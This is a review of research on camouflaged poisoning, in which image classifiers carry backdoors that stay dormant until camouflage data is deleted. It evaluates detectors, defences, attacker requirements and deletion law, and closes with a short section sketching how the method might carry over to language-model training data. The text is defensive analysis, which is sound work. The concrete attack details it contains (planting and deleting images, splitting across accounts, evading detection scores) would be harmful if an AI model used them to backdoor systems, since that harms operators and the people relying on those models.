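Zhao and colleagues also tested fine-pruning, which is meant to repair a network rather than detect a backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* explains that the method removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data, where a backdoor might be concentrated, and then trains the network further to recover its accuracy. In the dormant networks, the attack success rate was low before pruning and stayed low as more neurons were pruned. In the activated networks, it stayed high over a wide range of pruning and fell clearly only when ordinary accuracy also fell substantially.

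An operator who prunes a dormant network can't tell from a low attack success rate whether the pruning worked, because the rate was already low. Zhao and colleagues don't report what happens if the operator prunes first and deletes the camouflage afterwards, as a cautious operator would. Pruning first can't help with exact unlearning, which discards the pruned network, but it could matter with approximate unlearning.

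### Checks on the training data

There is much less evidence on data checks. Di and colleagues considered filters that remove outliers based on each training image's distance from its class average or from the target. They plotted these distances in the network's feature space for one successful attack on ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and 1% camouflage images. The planted images had a similar distribution to clean images of the same classes, so Di and colleagues conclude that filters based on feature distributions would not remove them.

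The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows only one run, chosen from the successful ones, and doesn't include a filter. Two groups of images can also be equally far from the class average and still differ, for example if one group is clustered on one side of it. A filter that looked for a shared direction might find planted images that a distance filter would miss.

The comparison also may not apply to the version of Di and colleagues' attack that uses Bullseye Polytope. They plotted distances only for gradient matching. Bullseye Polytope makes the poison resemble the target inside the network, which could move a poison photograph of a bird away from other birds. Distance filters measure that separation, and Di and colleagues say such filters could stop Poison Frogs, an older targeted attack.

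They also concede that other researchers have found defences against gradient-matching poison, and that these may stop the camouflaged version too. They argue that this doesn't undermine the paper, because its purpose was to show that such an attack exists and the attacker can always use a different kind of poison. That is a fair answer on the paper's main claim, but a defence that was already available might stop the best-studied camouflaged attack on a single target.

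Backdoor attacks often leave more obvious evidence in the data. Most put false labels on the poison, and an inspector might notice the triggers even without reading the labels. ReVeil's BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 adds 500 poison images and 2,500 camouflage images to 50,000 clean ones, and all 3,000 have a checkerboard in the same corner. A random sample of 100 training images would contain five or six of these on average, compared with about one if only the poison were added.

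Camouflage therefore makes the model look cleaner but leaves more evidence in the data. In the most extreme case, ReVeil's WaNet attack, planted images make up 37.5% of the training set. Individual warped images may look fine, but a provider would have reason to ask where so many came from. BAU leaves far less evidence, with only 400 planted images on CIFAR-10.

Camouflage might also help a program find the false labels. One way to look for labelling mistakes is to train a network on part of the data and compare its predictions with the labels on the rest. An ordinary backdoor can defeat this check because the network learns the trigger rule from some of the poison images and then predicts "airplane" for other triggered frogs, which matches their false labels. A camouflaged network would mostly predict "frog". At ReVeil's dormant ASR of 17.70%, its predictions would differ from about 410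 of the 500 poison labels. But the predictions of a network with 83% accuracy would also differ from the labels of about 8,500 clean images, so someone would have to look through all of these too. Alam and colleagues didn't test a check like this.

Zhao and colleagues' attack would be harder to find in the data because every label is correct and there is no fixed patch. The altered images they show closely resemble the originals, but they didn't run any filter on the training data, so it is unknown whether a program could detect patterns that people can't see.

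### Is a dormant network indistinguishable from a clean one?

Zhang and colleagues describe the network before deletion as a benign model without a backdoor. Taken literally, this would mean no examination of the network could reveal the attack. Cryptographers use a similar standard, under which no efficient test can tell two things apart noticeably better than guessing. Passing a few detectors falls far short of showing that a network meets either standard.

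With exact unlearning, a camouflaged attack can in principle leave no trace in the model trained before deletion. For example, when a linear model is trained with a linear loss, adding copies of the poison with flipped labels leaves the model's answers unchanged. So no check on a model's answers can catch every possible camouflaged attack, but the poison still has to be in the training data.

The backdoors researchers have built fall short of this, because someone who knows the trigger can usually tell a dormant network from a clean one by adding the trigger to test images. The table compares the dormant ASR with a rough estimate for a clean network, assuming the clean network is equally accurate and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. The ReVeil figures are for BadNets.

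| Attack and dataset | Number of classes | Rough clean rate | Dormant ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAU, MNIST | 10 | 0.13% | 4.84% |
| BAU, Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 1.08% | 1.90% |
| BAU, GTSRB | 43 | 0.09% | 5.09% |
| BAU, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.46% | 0.45% |
| ReVeil, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.88% | 17.70% |
| ReVeil, GTSRB | 43 | 0.15% | 7.57% |
| ReVeil, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.33% | 10.30% |
| ReVeil, Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.18% | 18.68% |

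An ASR of 5% on GTSRB is still about 50 times the rough clean rate, and ReVeil's dormant ASR on Tiny-ImageNet is about 100 times that rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the remaining 5% on MNIST and GTSRB and say lowering it further would take many more camouflage images, which would make the later deletion harder.

The estimates could easily be too low, because mistakes aren't evenly spread and a trigger can disturb a clean network too. For their own attack, Zhao and colleagues measured a rate of 3.93% in the unpoisoned network and 12.67% in the dormant one. The unpoisoned network's rate is more than five times what its accuracy would predict if mistakes were evenly spread. The gap between the two rates is smaller than the table might suggest, but a tester with the trigger could usually detect it with fewer than 100 images.

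BAU on CIFAR-10 is the exception. Its dormant ASR is lower than the estimate for a clean network, so this test wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The camouflage may have overcorrected and taught the network to avoid the attacker's label when the trigger is present, or ordinary networks may rarely choose that label by mistake.

An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test and has to find some other sign inside the network. Alam and colleagues believe the link between trigger and label survives camouflage, although their heat maps are weak evidence for it. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* describes something similar in networks that defenders had repaired. It identifies the neurons related to a backdoor and measures how similar their responses are in the repaired network and the original backdoored one. The similarity stayed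 high under various defences even though the ASR was low.

However, a camouflaged network learns from the poison and camouflage together from the start, so its trigger may never become as strongly linked to the label as in a repaired network, which once had an active backdoor. The measurement also requires the original backdoored network for comparison. A researcher could make one by training on the poison without the camouflage, but an operator would have to find the attack first.

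Song and colleagues write that existing unlearning-based attacks leave lasting traces that static analysis might detect. This supports the idea that dormant networks differ from clean ones. However, they make the claim to motivate their own attack, which is meant to remove its traces, and saying that analysis might detect traces is much weaker than demonstrating a detector.

### Defences nobody has tried on these attacks

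The tests by Di, Zhang, Alam, Zhao and their colleagues leave out several kinds of defence that could plausibly do better:

- **Searching for triggers among internal features.** *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes newer relatives of Neural Cleanse, including FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN. FeatureRE looks for a trigger in the network's learned features instead of its input pixels. If a dormant backdoor leaves a trace there, these methods have a better chance of finding it, but they may also need the trigger to change the network's final answer.
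- **Examining the parameters.** *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions defences that look for unusual statistics in a network's weights. These don't depend on the ASR directly, though camouflage may make the weights look more ordinary too.
- **Filtering the training data by activations.** Activation clustering, which Alam and colleagues cite but don't test, groups the training images under each label by their internal activations. Poison might form a separate group. ReVeil's false airplanes, for example, are mostly pictures of other things.
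- **Defences designed for gradient matching.** Di and colleagues name these as a possible answer to their attack but don't try them.

Recent papers on dormant backdoors mostly describe new attacks, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to offer a detector tested specifically on camouflaged backdoors. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* claims that existing defences work poorly against UNCLEAN. That attack uses several classes, which would make it harder to detect with Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for one label that stands out.

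Other attacks hide backdoors that activate when someone trains the model further. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), fine-tuning on harmless data activates the backdoor without further action by the attacker. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the same idea to pretrained image encoders, which other developers adapt to their own tasks. These backdoors pose the same problem for model checks as camouflage does, because they are inactive when the developer inspects the model. But a developer who downloads a finished encoder may never see its training data, while the victim of a camouflaged attack has the poison in its own training set and can search for it before training.

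## Detecting the attack when deletion is requested or carried out

When the attacker asks the operator to delete the camouflage, some planted images become much easier to notice because the request separates them from the rest of the training data. In ReVeil's BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, about one training image in eighteen has a checkerboard in the corner, but every image in the deletion request has one. Averaging the requested images would make the checkerboard stand out, because everything else in them varies.

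The requested images may also show the same subject. In Di and colleagues' attack, all the camouflage comes from the target's class, so the operator might receive a request to delete 300 photographs of deer, but an honest wildlife photographer could send the same request. Zhao and colleagues' camouflage would be harder to spot, because its trigger is faint and differs from image to image.

Alam and colleagues suggest examining the requested images and the model's outputs, but they call this a "naive defense" and don't test it.

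After updating the model, the operator can also compare it with the old one, but ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attack has occurred. Exact deletion barely changes accuracy, and First-Order unlearning lowered it considerably even when Zhao and colleagues deleted random clean images, so a drop isn't clearly suspicious.

### Scoring the requested images

Zhang and colleagues propose two detectors that score each image submitted for deletion before any retraining. Both use only the model's output probabilities, so they take little computation and the operator doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's label.

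Model Uncertainty computes the Gini impurity of the model's answer,

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. If the model gives a frog 98% for "frog" and 2% for "airplane", the impurity is 0.04. If it gives 60% and 40%, the impurity is 0.48. A trained model is usually confident about its own training images, but the poison and the camouflage pull it in opposite directions, so it should be less sure about both.

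Sub-Model Similarity works only with SISA. It is the standard deviation of the probabilities that the shards' models give to the image's true class, so despite the name, a high value means that the models disagree. Probabilities of 99%, 98% and 97% give about 0.01, while 95%, 50% and 35% give about 0.25. The idea is that only the model trained on a camouflage image is confident about it, because the other models have learned from different camouflage and poison images.

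The operator refuses a request if the score is above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues don't give a value for the threshold or say how many honest requests it would block. They report the AUROC instead, here the probability that a random camouflage image scores higher than a random clean one. These are the results before any deletion:

| Dataset | Uncertainty, noisy copies, one model | Uncertainty, square trigger, one model | Uncertainty, square trigger, five shards | Disagreement, square trigger, five shards | Disagreement, square trigger, nine shards |
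|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| GTSRB | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.755 |

The uncertainty score almost perfectly identifies the noisy copies in BAU's single-image attack. It is less reliable for the backdoor version, and splitting the training data into five shards lowers its average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues suggest the score drops because each shard's model trains on less clean data than a single model would but nearly as many camouflage images, so it fits the camouflage better and becomes more confident about it.

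Sharding weakens the disagreement score for a different reason. Models trained on less data generalise less well, so they also disagree about clean images. The average falls from 0.85 with three shards to 0.77 with nine. Adding shards to make the attack harder therefore makes these detectors less accurate.

The uncertainty score also ignores the image's label. If the model confidently classifies a triggered frog as an airplane, the impurity is low. This might explain why the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 backdoor fell from 0.958 to 0.806 between the deletion of 60% and 80% of the camouflage, when the backdoor was becoming active. Only 20 camouflage images were left by then, so the drop could also be chance. The operator knows the training labels and could easily check the predictions against them too.

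### One image or a whole request

Zhang and colleagues tested equal numbers of clean and camouflage images, but most real deletion requests would presumably be honest. A threshold that let 90% of clean images through would block 1,000 out of 10,000. A few hundred camouflage images would be a minority of the blocked images even if the detector caught them all.

Averaging the scores over all the images in a request should improve detection. On GTSRB with five shards, the uncertainty score for a single image has an AUROC of 0.645. If the scores were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the average over 20 images would have an AUROC of about 0.95. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because one person's images may all be unusual in the same way. The attacker could also reduce it by spreading the requests over several accounts or including some ordinary images.

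### Camouflage that passes the detectors

Zhang and colleagues warn that carefully designed camouflage might evade the uncertainty score, and UBA-Inf's optimised camouflage largely does. The table shows UBA-Inf's attack success rate (ASR) when the operator refuses to delete the images that a detector flags and carries out the remaining deletions exactly. Without a detector, the ASR was between 82% and 100%.

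| Dataset | Uncertainty, one model | Disagreement, three shards | Disagreement, five shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.20% | 92.09% | 90.99% |
| MNIST | 90.21% | 23.00% | 59.86% |
| GTSRB | 86.92% | 1.68% | 55.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 81.38% | 77.23% | 76.45% |

The threshold for the uncertainty score let through 90% of clean images and enough camouflage images to activate the backdoor on most triggered inputs. The disagreement score stopped the attack on GTSRB with three shards and mostly stopped it on MNIST, but it was much less effective with five shards and hardly worked on the other two datasets.

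The same uncertainty threshold worked better against a reimplementation of BAU. On CIFAR-10, the detector limited the rise in the backdoor's ASR, from 36.71% before deletion to 42.34% afterwards. Screening deletion requests can therefore stop simple camouflage, but these two detection scores aren't enough against an attacker who optimises the images.

Newer defences at this stage are mostly proposals or address other attacks. *FedMUA* (2025) describes a defence for federated learning in which the server treats gradient updates above the upper quartile as malicious and multiplies them by a factor such as 0.1 or 0.5. It targets crafted deletion requests that cause a misclassification, not camouflaged poisoning. A quartile rule would also flag about a quarter of the updates when every request is honest, and shrinking those updates would leave some honest users' data only partly removed from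 the model.

Liu and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model for anomalies while it unlearns, which is sensible but not a specific test for this attack. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) also covers backdoors activated by deletion, but the defences it cites aim to limit information leaks.

### Scanning the updated model

The operator can also repeat the backdoor scan after the deletion. The camouflage no longer hides the backdoor, so existing scanners should be able to find it, as Zhang and colleagues expect for BAU.

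UBA-Inf with a small patch as its trigger became detectable after deletion. On CIFAR-10, the magnitude of its Neural Cleanse index rose from 0.75 before deletion to 4.82 after full retraining, above the threshold of 2. The same backdoor without camouflage also scored 4.82. Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor after two kinds of approximate unlearning, but two other scanners, Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA, found it only after full retraining.

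Detection also depends on the trigger. All three scanners missed the activated backdoor when UBA-Inf used an optimised trigger called Narcissus, and STRIP also missed Zhao and colleagues' activated backdoor. A clean scan after deletion is good evidence that the model has no backdoor triggered by a simple patch, but weak evidence that it has none with a trigger designed to avoid scanners.

Scanning every update takes a lot of computation. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch for each label, and Zhang and colleagues ran it five times on every shard's model. With ten labels and nine shards, one scan takes 450 searches. If the attacker splits the request into ten batches and the operator scans after each, the total rises to 4,500 searches. The scans could easily take more computation than the approximate updates they are meant to check.

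Repeated scans also produce more false alarms. By the rough estimate given earlier, about one clean ten-class network in five has a label that passes Neural Cleanse's threshold. If ten scans were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.79^{10} \approx 0.91.$$

Successive models share most of their training data, so the real figure is probably lower, but an operator would still need a way to handle false alarms.

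Small batches also make the early scans less useful. BAU's ASR is still below 13% on average after the operator has deleted half of the camouflage, so the first five of ten scans examine a model whose backdoor is almost dormant. Neural Cleanse only just flagged ReVeil's BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, even when the backdoor worked on most triggered inputs. If BAU behaves similarly, the anomaly index may not pass the threshold until the last batch or two.

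An operator who scans only the first few updates would therefore stop too early. Comparing each model only with its predecessor may also miss the attack, because each change may look harmless. It would be better to track the total amount each contributor has deleted and compare the new model with the one from before that contributor's first request.

### An error on one unknown input

Trigger scans don't help against targeted poisoning even after activation, because the error affects one unaltered image and there is no trigger to find.

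The operator can test the retrained model on the images that matter most, such as well-known pictures that a moderation filter has to block. This could catch the error in Di and colleagues' election scenario, but only if the politician's picture is among the images tested. A large random sample wouldn't help much because it probably wouldn't include the target. Even if it did, the target's new label might not attract attention, since retraining also changes some ordinary answers by chance.

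The operator could also keep the old model running alongside the new one for a while and send disagreements to a human moderator. When the attacker uploads the politician's picture, the old model blocks it and the new one lets it through, so the moderator sees it. This would also catch many triggered inputs, because a dormant model usually gives them the correct label. Nobody appears to have tested this on a camouflaged attack. The drawback is that the old model still contains what it learned from the images the operator was supposed to delete.

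### Finding the remaining poison

An alarm doesn't show the operator which images are poison. The best place to look is the rest of the data from the same contributor. If the trigger is a fixed pattern, the operator can also search the training data for other images that contain it. In BAU's single-image attack, the poison consists of near-copies of the images requested for deletion, with a different label. Gradient-matching poison is harder to find because it comes from a different class and doesn't visibly resemble the camouflage.

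The operator could also compare the model before and after deletion. The camouflage makes it harder for the model to fit the false labels on the poison, so deleting the camouflage should lower the loss on those images, perhaps by more than on almost any others. The operator could rank the remaining training images by how much their loss fell and inspect those at the top. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test. It is less promising for clean-label poison, which the model can fit without using the trigger.

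The operator may still find only part of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster measured how much poison different methods "heal" in this situation, meaning how often the repaired model classifies triggered inputs correctly. They poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and varied how much of the poison the operator had found, from a single image to all of it. On average, full retraining without the identified poison healed 40.68%, an earlier method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) healed 83.41%, and their own method healed 93.72%. Their method also reduced ordinary accuracy less than SSD did, by an average of 1.41% compared with 5.68%.

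Their method changes the existing model without retraining it. For each parameter $\theta_i$, it estimates how strongly the outputs depend on that parameter, once for the known poison ($\Omega_i^{known}$) and once for the training data as a whole ($\Omega_i^{all}$). If $\Omega_i^{known}$ is more than $\alpha$ times $\Omega_i^{all}$, it multiplies the parameter by

$$\beta = \min\left(\lambda \, \frac{\Omega_i^{all}}{\Omega_i^{known}}, \; 1\right).$$

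For example, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a parameter that matters 25 times as much for the known poison as for the full data shrinks to 4% of its value. The undiscovered poison is a small share of the data, so it has too little effect on $\Omega_i^{all}$ to protect the backdoor. Schoepf and Foster choose the settings by tracking how far accuracy on the known poison falls.

The test used ordinary, active backdoors without camouflage, and the operator already knew at least one poison image. In a camouflaged attack, the deletion request points to the camouflage images instead. Using those in place of known poison might weaken the response to the trigger, but it might also weaken what suppresses the backdoor. The method for choosing the settings would fail too. Lower accuracy on poison with false labels means that the backdoor is disappearing, but camouflage and clean-label poison have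 true labels, so lower accuracy on them only means that the model is being damaged. The 93.72% therefore can't be taken as a success rate against camouflaged attacks.

Repairing the model is also only a temporary fix if the poison stays in the data, because the next full retraining restores the backdoor.

### Granting the deletion but delaying the release

When a detector flags a request, Zhang and colleagues give the operator two options: reject it, or carry it out and scan the updated model. Rejection keeps the attack dormant but may deny honest people the right to deletion they have under laws such as the EU's GDPR. An uncertainty score doesn't show that somebody is acting in bad faith, because models are often uncertain about blurry, rare or ambiguous images too. Rejection would most affect people with such images.

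It makes more sense to treat the deletion and the release of the new model as separate decisions. The operator can delete the stored images immediately and prepare the update, but keep it out of service until the checks are finished. This delay disadvantages the person who made the request, because the old model still reflects their data while it remains in use. The operator would have to keep the delay short or take the old model offline. Detector experiments can't determine how long a delay the law allows.

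If a deletion request looks suspicious, the operator can grant it and also remove the account's other images before retraining. If that account supplied both the poison and the camouflage, only clean data remains, and the attack fails even if the operator never identifies the target. If the suspicion is wrong, the operator loses some training data, but the honest user still gets the deletion. The policy fails if the attacker uploaded the poison from a different account.

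If the backdoor's trigger is known, the operator can also replace the camouflage. The operator deletes the attacker's images, adds the trigger to some of its own clean images, and trains on these with their true labels. This repair, which Neural Cleanse also uses, should suppress the backdoor without keeping any data that someone asked to have deleted. It wouldn't work against targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to add.

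## What an attacker would need outside the laboratory

In the published experiments, the researchers put the planted images into the training data, carry out the deletion and test the updated model themselves. A real attacker depends on an operator who accepts the planted data, keeps enough of it, and updates the model without the camouflage. The attacker must then be able to send an input to the updated model.

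### Getting the data accepted

Alam et al. and Zhang et al. assume that malicious users can contribute some of the training data. This is plausible, but none of the papers reports submitting planted images to a working service.

BAU and ReVeil need poison with false labels, so they work only if the operator trusts the labels that users supply. If paid annotators label the images, they will call a frog with a checkerboard in the corner a frog. The poison then has the same label as the camouflage and helps to suppress the backdoor. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem, and Zhao and colleagues give attackers' limited control over labels as a reason for using them.

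The election scenario in Di and colleagues' paper has a different difficulty, because the camouflage images come from the target's true class, which is "unsafe". The attacker would have to upload hundreds of images that the platform is supposed to block, hope that it adds them to the training data as examples of unsafe content, and later persuade it to delete them. The platform might well ban the account first, or keep the images as evidence.

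### Knowledge of the victim's model

The attack by Di and colleagues requires the most knowledge. The attacker has to know the network's architecture and compute gradients on a trained copy, for example by obtaining the training dataset and training one. Di and colleagues relaxed the requirement to know the architecture in small transfer tests.

UBA-Inf and Zhao and colleagues' method replace this access with a surrogate model and auxiliary data. For UBA-Inf, Huang and colleagues set aside 10% of the victim's training set as the attacker's data, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. A real attacker would have to collect similar images elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' attacker trains a surrogate that closely resembles the victim's network, although their attack also worked when the architectures differed. As written, their algorithm takes the training set itself as an input, so it is unclear how well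 it would work with data that only roughly resembles the victim's.

BAU and ReVeil require neither a model nor outside data, but their designers could see the results while choosing the settings, which a real attacker couldn't do. For BAU, Zhang and colleagues used different ratios of poison to camouflage on different datasets and adjusted the numbers again for each way of dividing the data. For ReVeil, Alam and colleagues kept the ratio of camouflage to poison fixed but adjusted the triggers' settings to make the backdoors strong. They also set the amount of poison as a share of the clean data, so an attacker has to know roughly how large the dataset is.

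Attackers without any of this information could still plant the images, but they would have to guess the amounts. Even they would probably want to train their own model to test the settings.

### Images, accounts and requests

The amounts of planted data differ enormously. These are settings used on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images:

| Attack | Poison images | Camouflage images | Images to delete |
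|---|---|---|---|
| BAU, single image | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| BAU, square trigger | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Di and colleagues, six-network test | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| UBA-Inf, BadNets trigger | 400 or 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 | 1,500 | 250 |
| ReVeil, BadNets trigger | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| ReVeil, FTrojan trigger | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| ReVeil, BppAttack trigger | 1,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
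| ReVeil, WaNet trigger | 5,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The attacks don't all work equally well at these settings, so the table isn't a ranking. The figure of 250 deletions for Zhao and colleagues' attack is doubtful for exact unlearning, as discussed earlier.

The same number of planted images makes up a smaller share of the data when they are added to it than when they replace existing images. ReVeil's formula adds them to the clean data, so they make up 37.5% of the final training set for WaNet and 5.7% for BadNets. Di and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues altered images already in the dataset, so its size stayed the same.

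None of these papers tests a limit on how much one person can contribute. Suppose a service accepts 100 images per account. The attacker would then need 4 accounts for BAU's square trigger, 6 for Di and colleagues' attack, 20 for Zhao and colleagues', 30 for ReVeil with BadNets and 300 for ReVeil with WaNet, and 250 of those 300 accounts would have to request deletion. Huang and colleagues assume that services that train only once limit the number of deletion requests they accept, and such a limit would rule out the largest attacks.

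Using several accounts lets the attacker keep the poison and the camouflage separate. This is necessary if a service deletes data only when a user closes an account, because closing a shared account would remove both.

These numbers are harder to apply to a dataset of ten million images. ReVeil's BadNets attack would take 600,000 planted images if the attacker has to control the same share of the data, but 3,000 might be enough if the number matters more. There is some reason to expect the number to matter for backdoors, because the clean images don't have the trigger. But nobody seems to have tested a camouflaged attack on a dataset close to that size.

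### How much of the planted data has to survive

An operator may collect only some of the planted images. When Di and colleagues removed random shares of both sets, the attack as a whole gave the erratic results mentioned earlier. Separate figures for poisoning and camouflaging are a little more informative:

| Share of each set lost | Poisoning | Camouflaging | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
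| 10% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 20% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 30% | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 40% | 1 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

Poisoning worked in 16 of 20 runs when up to 30% of the planted images were lost, but in only one of five when 40% were lost, so there may be a real drop in the success rate between those two levels of loss. Di and colleagues don't give the original size of the sets for this test, so it is hard to say how many images the attack needs.

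The test also makes the attack easier than real data collection would, because it always shrinks the poison and camouflage sets by the same share. If they come from different accounts or websites, the operator might lose most of one and keep the other. The attack becomes harmless if the poison is lost, while losing the camouflage exposes the error early.

Surviving images may also be altered before they reach the model. Zhao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with random flips, rotations and crops, and their backdoor still worked.

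### Does the law require a model update?

Deleting a stored image does not trigger the attack until the operator updates or replaces the model. The attacker therefore needs an operator who also removes the deleted data's influence from the model, and it is unclear whether the law generally requires this.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. The operator normally has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. The article does not mention trained models. It also covers only personal data, and a photograph of a frog usually isn't personal data unless something connects it to an identifiable person, such as the account that uploaded it. An attacker who plants photographs of faces would therefore have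 a much stronger claim to erasure than one who plants images of animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain the data through queries. If a company developed a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase part of the training data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. But the opinion does not create a general duty to retrain after every valid erasure request.

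In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC's order required the company to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Di and colleagues cite the case, along with guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, as a sign that deletion duties may extend to models.

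Legal support for requiring a model update after a deletion request is limited. The FTC was responding to alleged deception rather than enforcing an individual deletion request. The UK regulator's guidance on AI says that deleting training data does not normally require erasing the models built on it, unless they contain the data or someone could infer the data from them. The legal case for updating a model is therefore strongest when the model can reproduce or reveal its training data. This is harder to show for small image classifiers, on which researchers have mostly demonstrated camouflaged attacks.

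An order to destroy a model wouldn't activate the attack by itself. The company would also have to train a replacement on data that still included the poison.

### What operators do in practice

Huang and colleagues write that cloud products widely support unlearning, citing the user-deletion interface of Google Analytics and the data-deletion requests that OpenAI and Meta accept. These examples show that companies delete records, but not that anyone removes the records' influence from a trained model, which is the step the attacker needs.

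When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it told users that opting out later would keep their earlier chats out of future training but would not change models it had already trained. No large provider seems to have publicly described, in 2025 or 2026, retraining a deployed model or applying unlearning to it for each deletion request.

Under a policy like this, a camouflaged attack activates when the operator next trains a model on the stored data. That could be months after the deletion request, so the attacker loses most of the control over timing. The poison might also be gone by then, because the operator may have switched to a different dataset or filtered the old one more strictly.

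The attack doesn't always require the operator to keep the original training data. Huang and colleagues consider services that lose access to it once training is finished. These services can't retrain, but they can use a gradient-based update that needs only the images to be deleted. With UBA-Inf, this update raised the backdoor's attack success rate from around 22% to above 80%, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. The rate reached about 70% at update strengths that barely affected accuracy when used to delete random clean images. The poison had already changed the model's parameters, so the update only had to weaken the camouflage. A service that offered this kind of quick deletion would let the attacker control the timing, which slower operators don't.

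### Retraining without a deletion request

UBA-Inf, as Huang and colleagues define it, can't work if the provider offers no unlearning. Di and colleagues introduce camouflaged poisoning more broadly, as a threat wherever someone can induce retraining. The broader attack requires only that a later model learn from the poison and not from the camouflage. This could happen in several ways, though none of these papers tests them.

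Opting out of future training is the simplest way for an attacker to get the camouflage images removed. It has the same effect on the next model as a deletion request, and the attacker doesn't have to show that the images are personal data. A copyright complaint could also work if the attacker owns the rights to the images.

Scraped images can disappear from a training set without a deletion request. Suppose an attacker hosts poison on one website and camouflage on another, and an operator collects both. If the attacker takes the camouflage site offline and the operator downloads the collection again before the next training run, the camouflage is gone. Detectors that score images submitted for deletion don't help, because the operator never receives a request. But an operator who kept copies from the first download would still have the camouflage. For an operator who first downloads the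 images after the site is gone, the attack is ordinary poisoning with no dormant phase.

Routine expiry could also remove the camouflage. If a service trains every month on the past twelve months of uploads, an attacker could upload camouflage in January and poison in February. The following January's images would replace the camouflage while the poison remained for another month, so the model trained then could have an active backdoor. The attacker would know the date in advance if the service published its retention period. Nobody would have to approve the deletion, but the poison would also expire a month later.

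These routes make the attack less dependent on deletion law but also less precise, because an attacker who can't check what the operator has stored won't know whether the camouflage is gone.

### Using the activated model

Liu and colleagues distinguish between people who contribute data, people who request its deletion and people who use the model. A camouflaged attack requires all three roles. On a social media platform, the same user can easily fill them by uploading images, deleting them and later posting the target.

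Alam and colleagues argue that ReVeil is well suited to attacking a company like Clearview AI, which trains face-recognition software on publicly scraped photographs and sells it to law enforcement, because the attacker doesn't need access to the model. That may help with planting the data. But the attacker would still need the police to search with a photograph that contains the trigger, and could not easily check whether the backdoor was active. Software that matches a face against a large database also performs a different task from the classifiers Alam and colleagues tested, which sort images into fixed classes.

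An attacker who can query the model may be able to check on the attack, as Huang and colleagues' attacker does to decide when to send the deletion request. But each check with a triggered image gives the operator a chance to notice the trigger. In a targeted attack, the obvious check is to submit the target itself, which could also draw the operator's attention.

The trigger also has to reach the model intact. The researchers added the triggers to the test images digitally. Zhang and colleagues put BAU's white square in the corner partly because most images have only background there. A sticker on a traffic sign would move with the sign, but this trigger stays in the corner of the camera's cropped image, and an attacker at the roadside can't control how the image is cropped. The GTSRB results are therefore better evidence for attacks on uploaded pictures than for attacks on cars.

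### Beyond small image classifiers

The evidence for all of these attacks comes mostly from small, standard image datasets. The largest in the main studies of image attacks is Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The attacked neural networks are all convolutional, an older design than the transformers behind today's large models. Huang and colleagues' networks classified only about 55% of Tiny-ImageNet images correctly, partly because the researchers trained them without data augmentation, so even this test does not closely resemble a realistic deployment.

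*BadFU* extends camouflaged poisoning to federated learning, and the attack on graph networks mentioned earlier extends it beyond images.

No published experiment seems to have planted poison and camouflage in a language model's training data and then deleted the camouflage. In the nearest work, *Forgetting to Forget*, the unlearning step itself creates the backdoor, rather than exposing an older poison by removing its camouflage. Its tests used MUSE-Books, a benchmark that measures whether a model still remembers the content and wording of certain books. Triggers in the middle or at the end of a prompt did not recover the forgotten material.

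The basic mechanism could plausibly apply to text. An attacker could plant some documents in which an unusual phrase leads to a harmful answer and others in which the same phrase leads to a normal one, then have the second group removed. Whether this works would depend on how the model generalises from the phrase and on what happens in later rounds of training. Exact unlearning would require retraining a large language model from scratch, which makes little economic sense for a few hundred documents, so the attacker would probably have to wait for the next model or rely on an approximate update.

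There also seems to be no recorded case of a camouflaged poisoning attack on a working system. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a single misclassified picture after a routine update would look like an ordinary mistake, and an operator would have little reason to connect it with a deletion request made months earlier.
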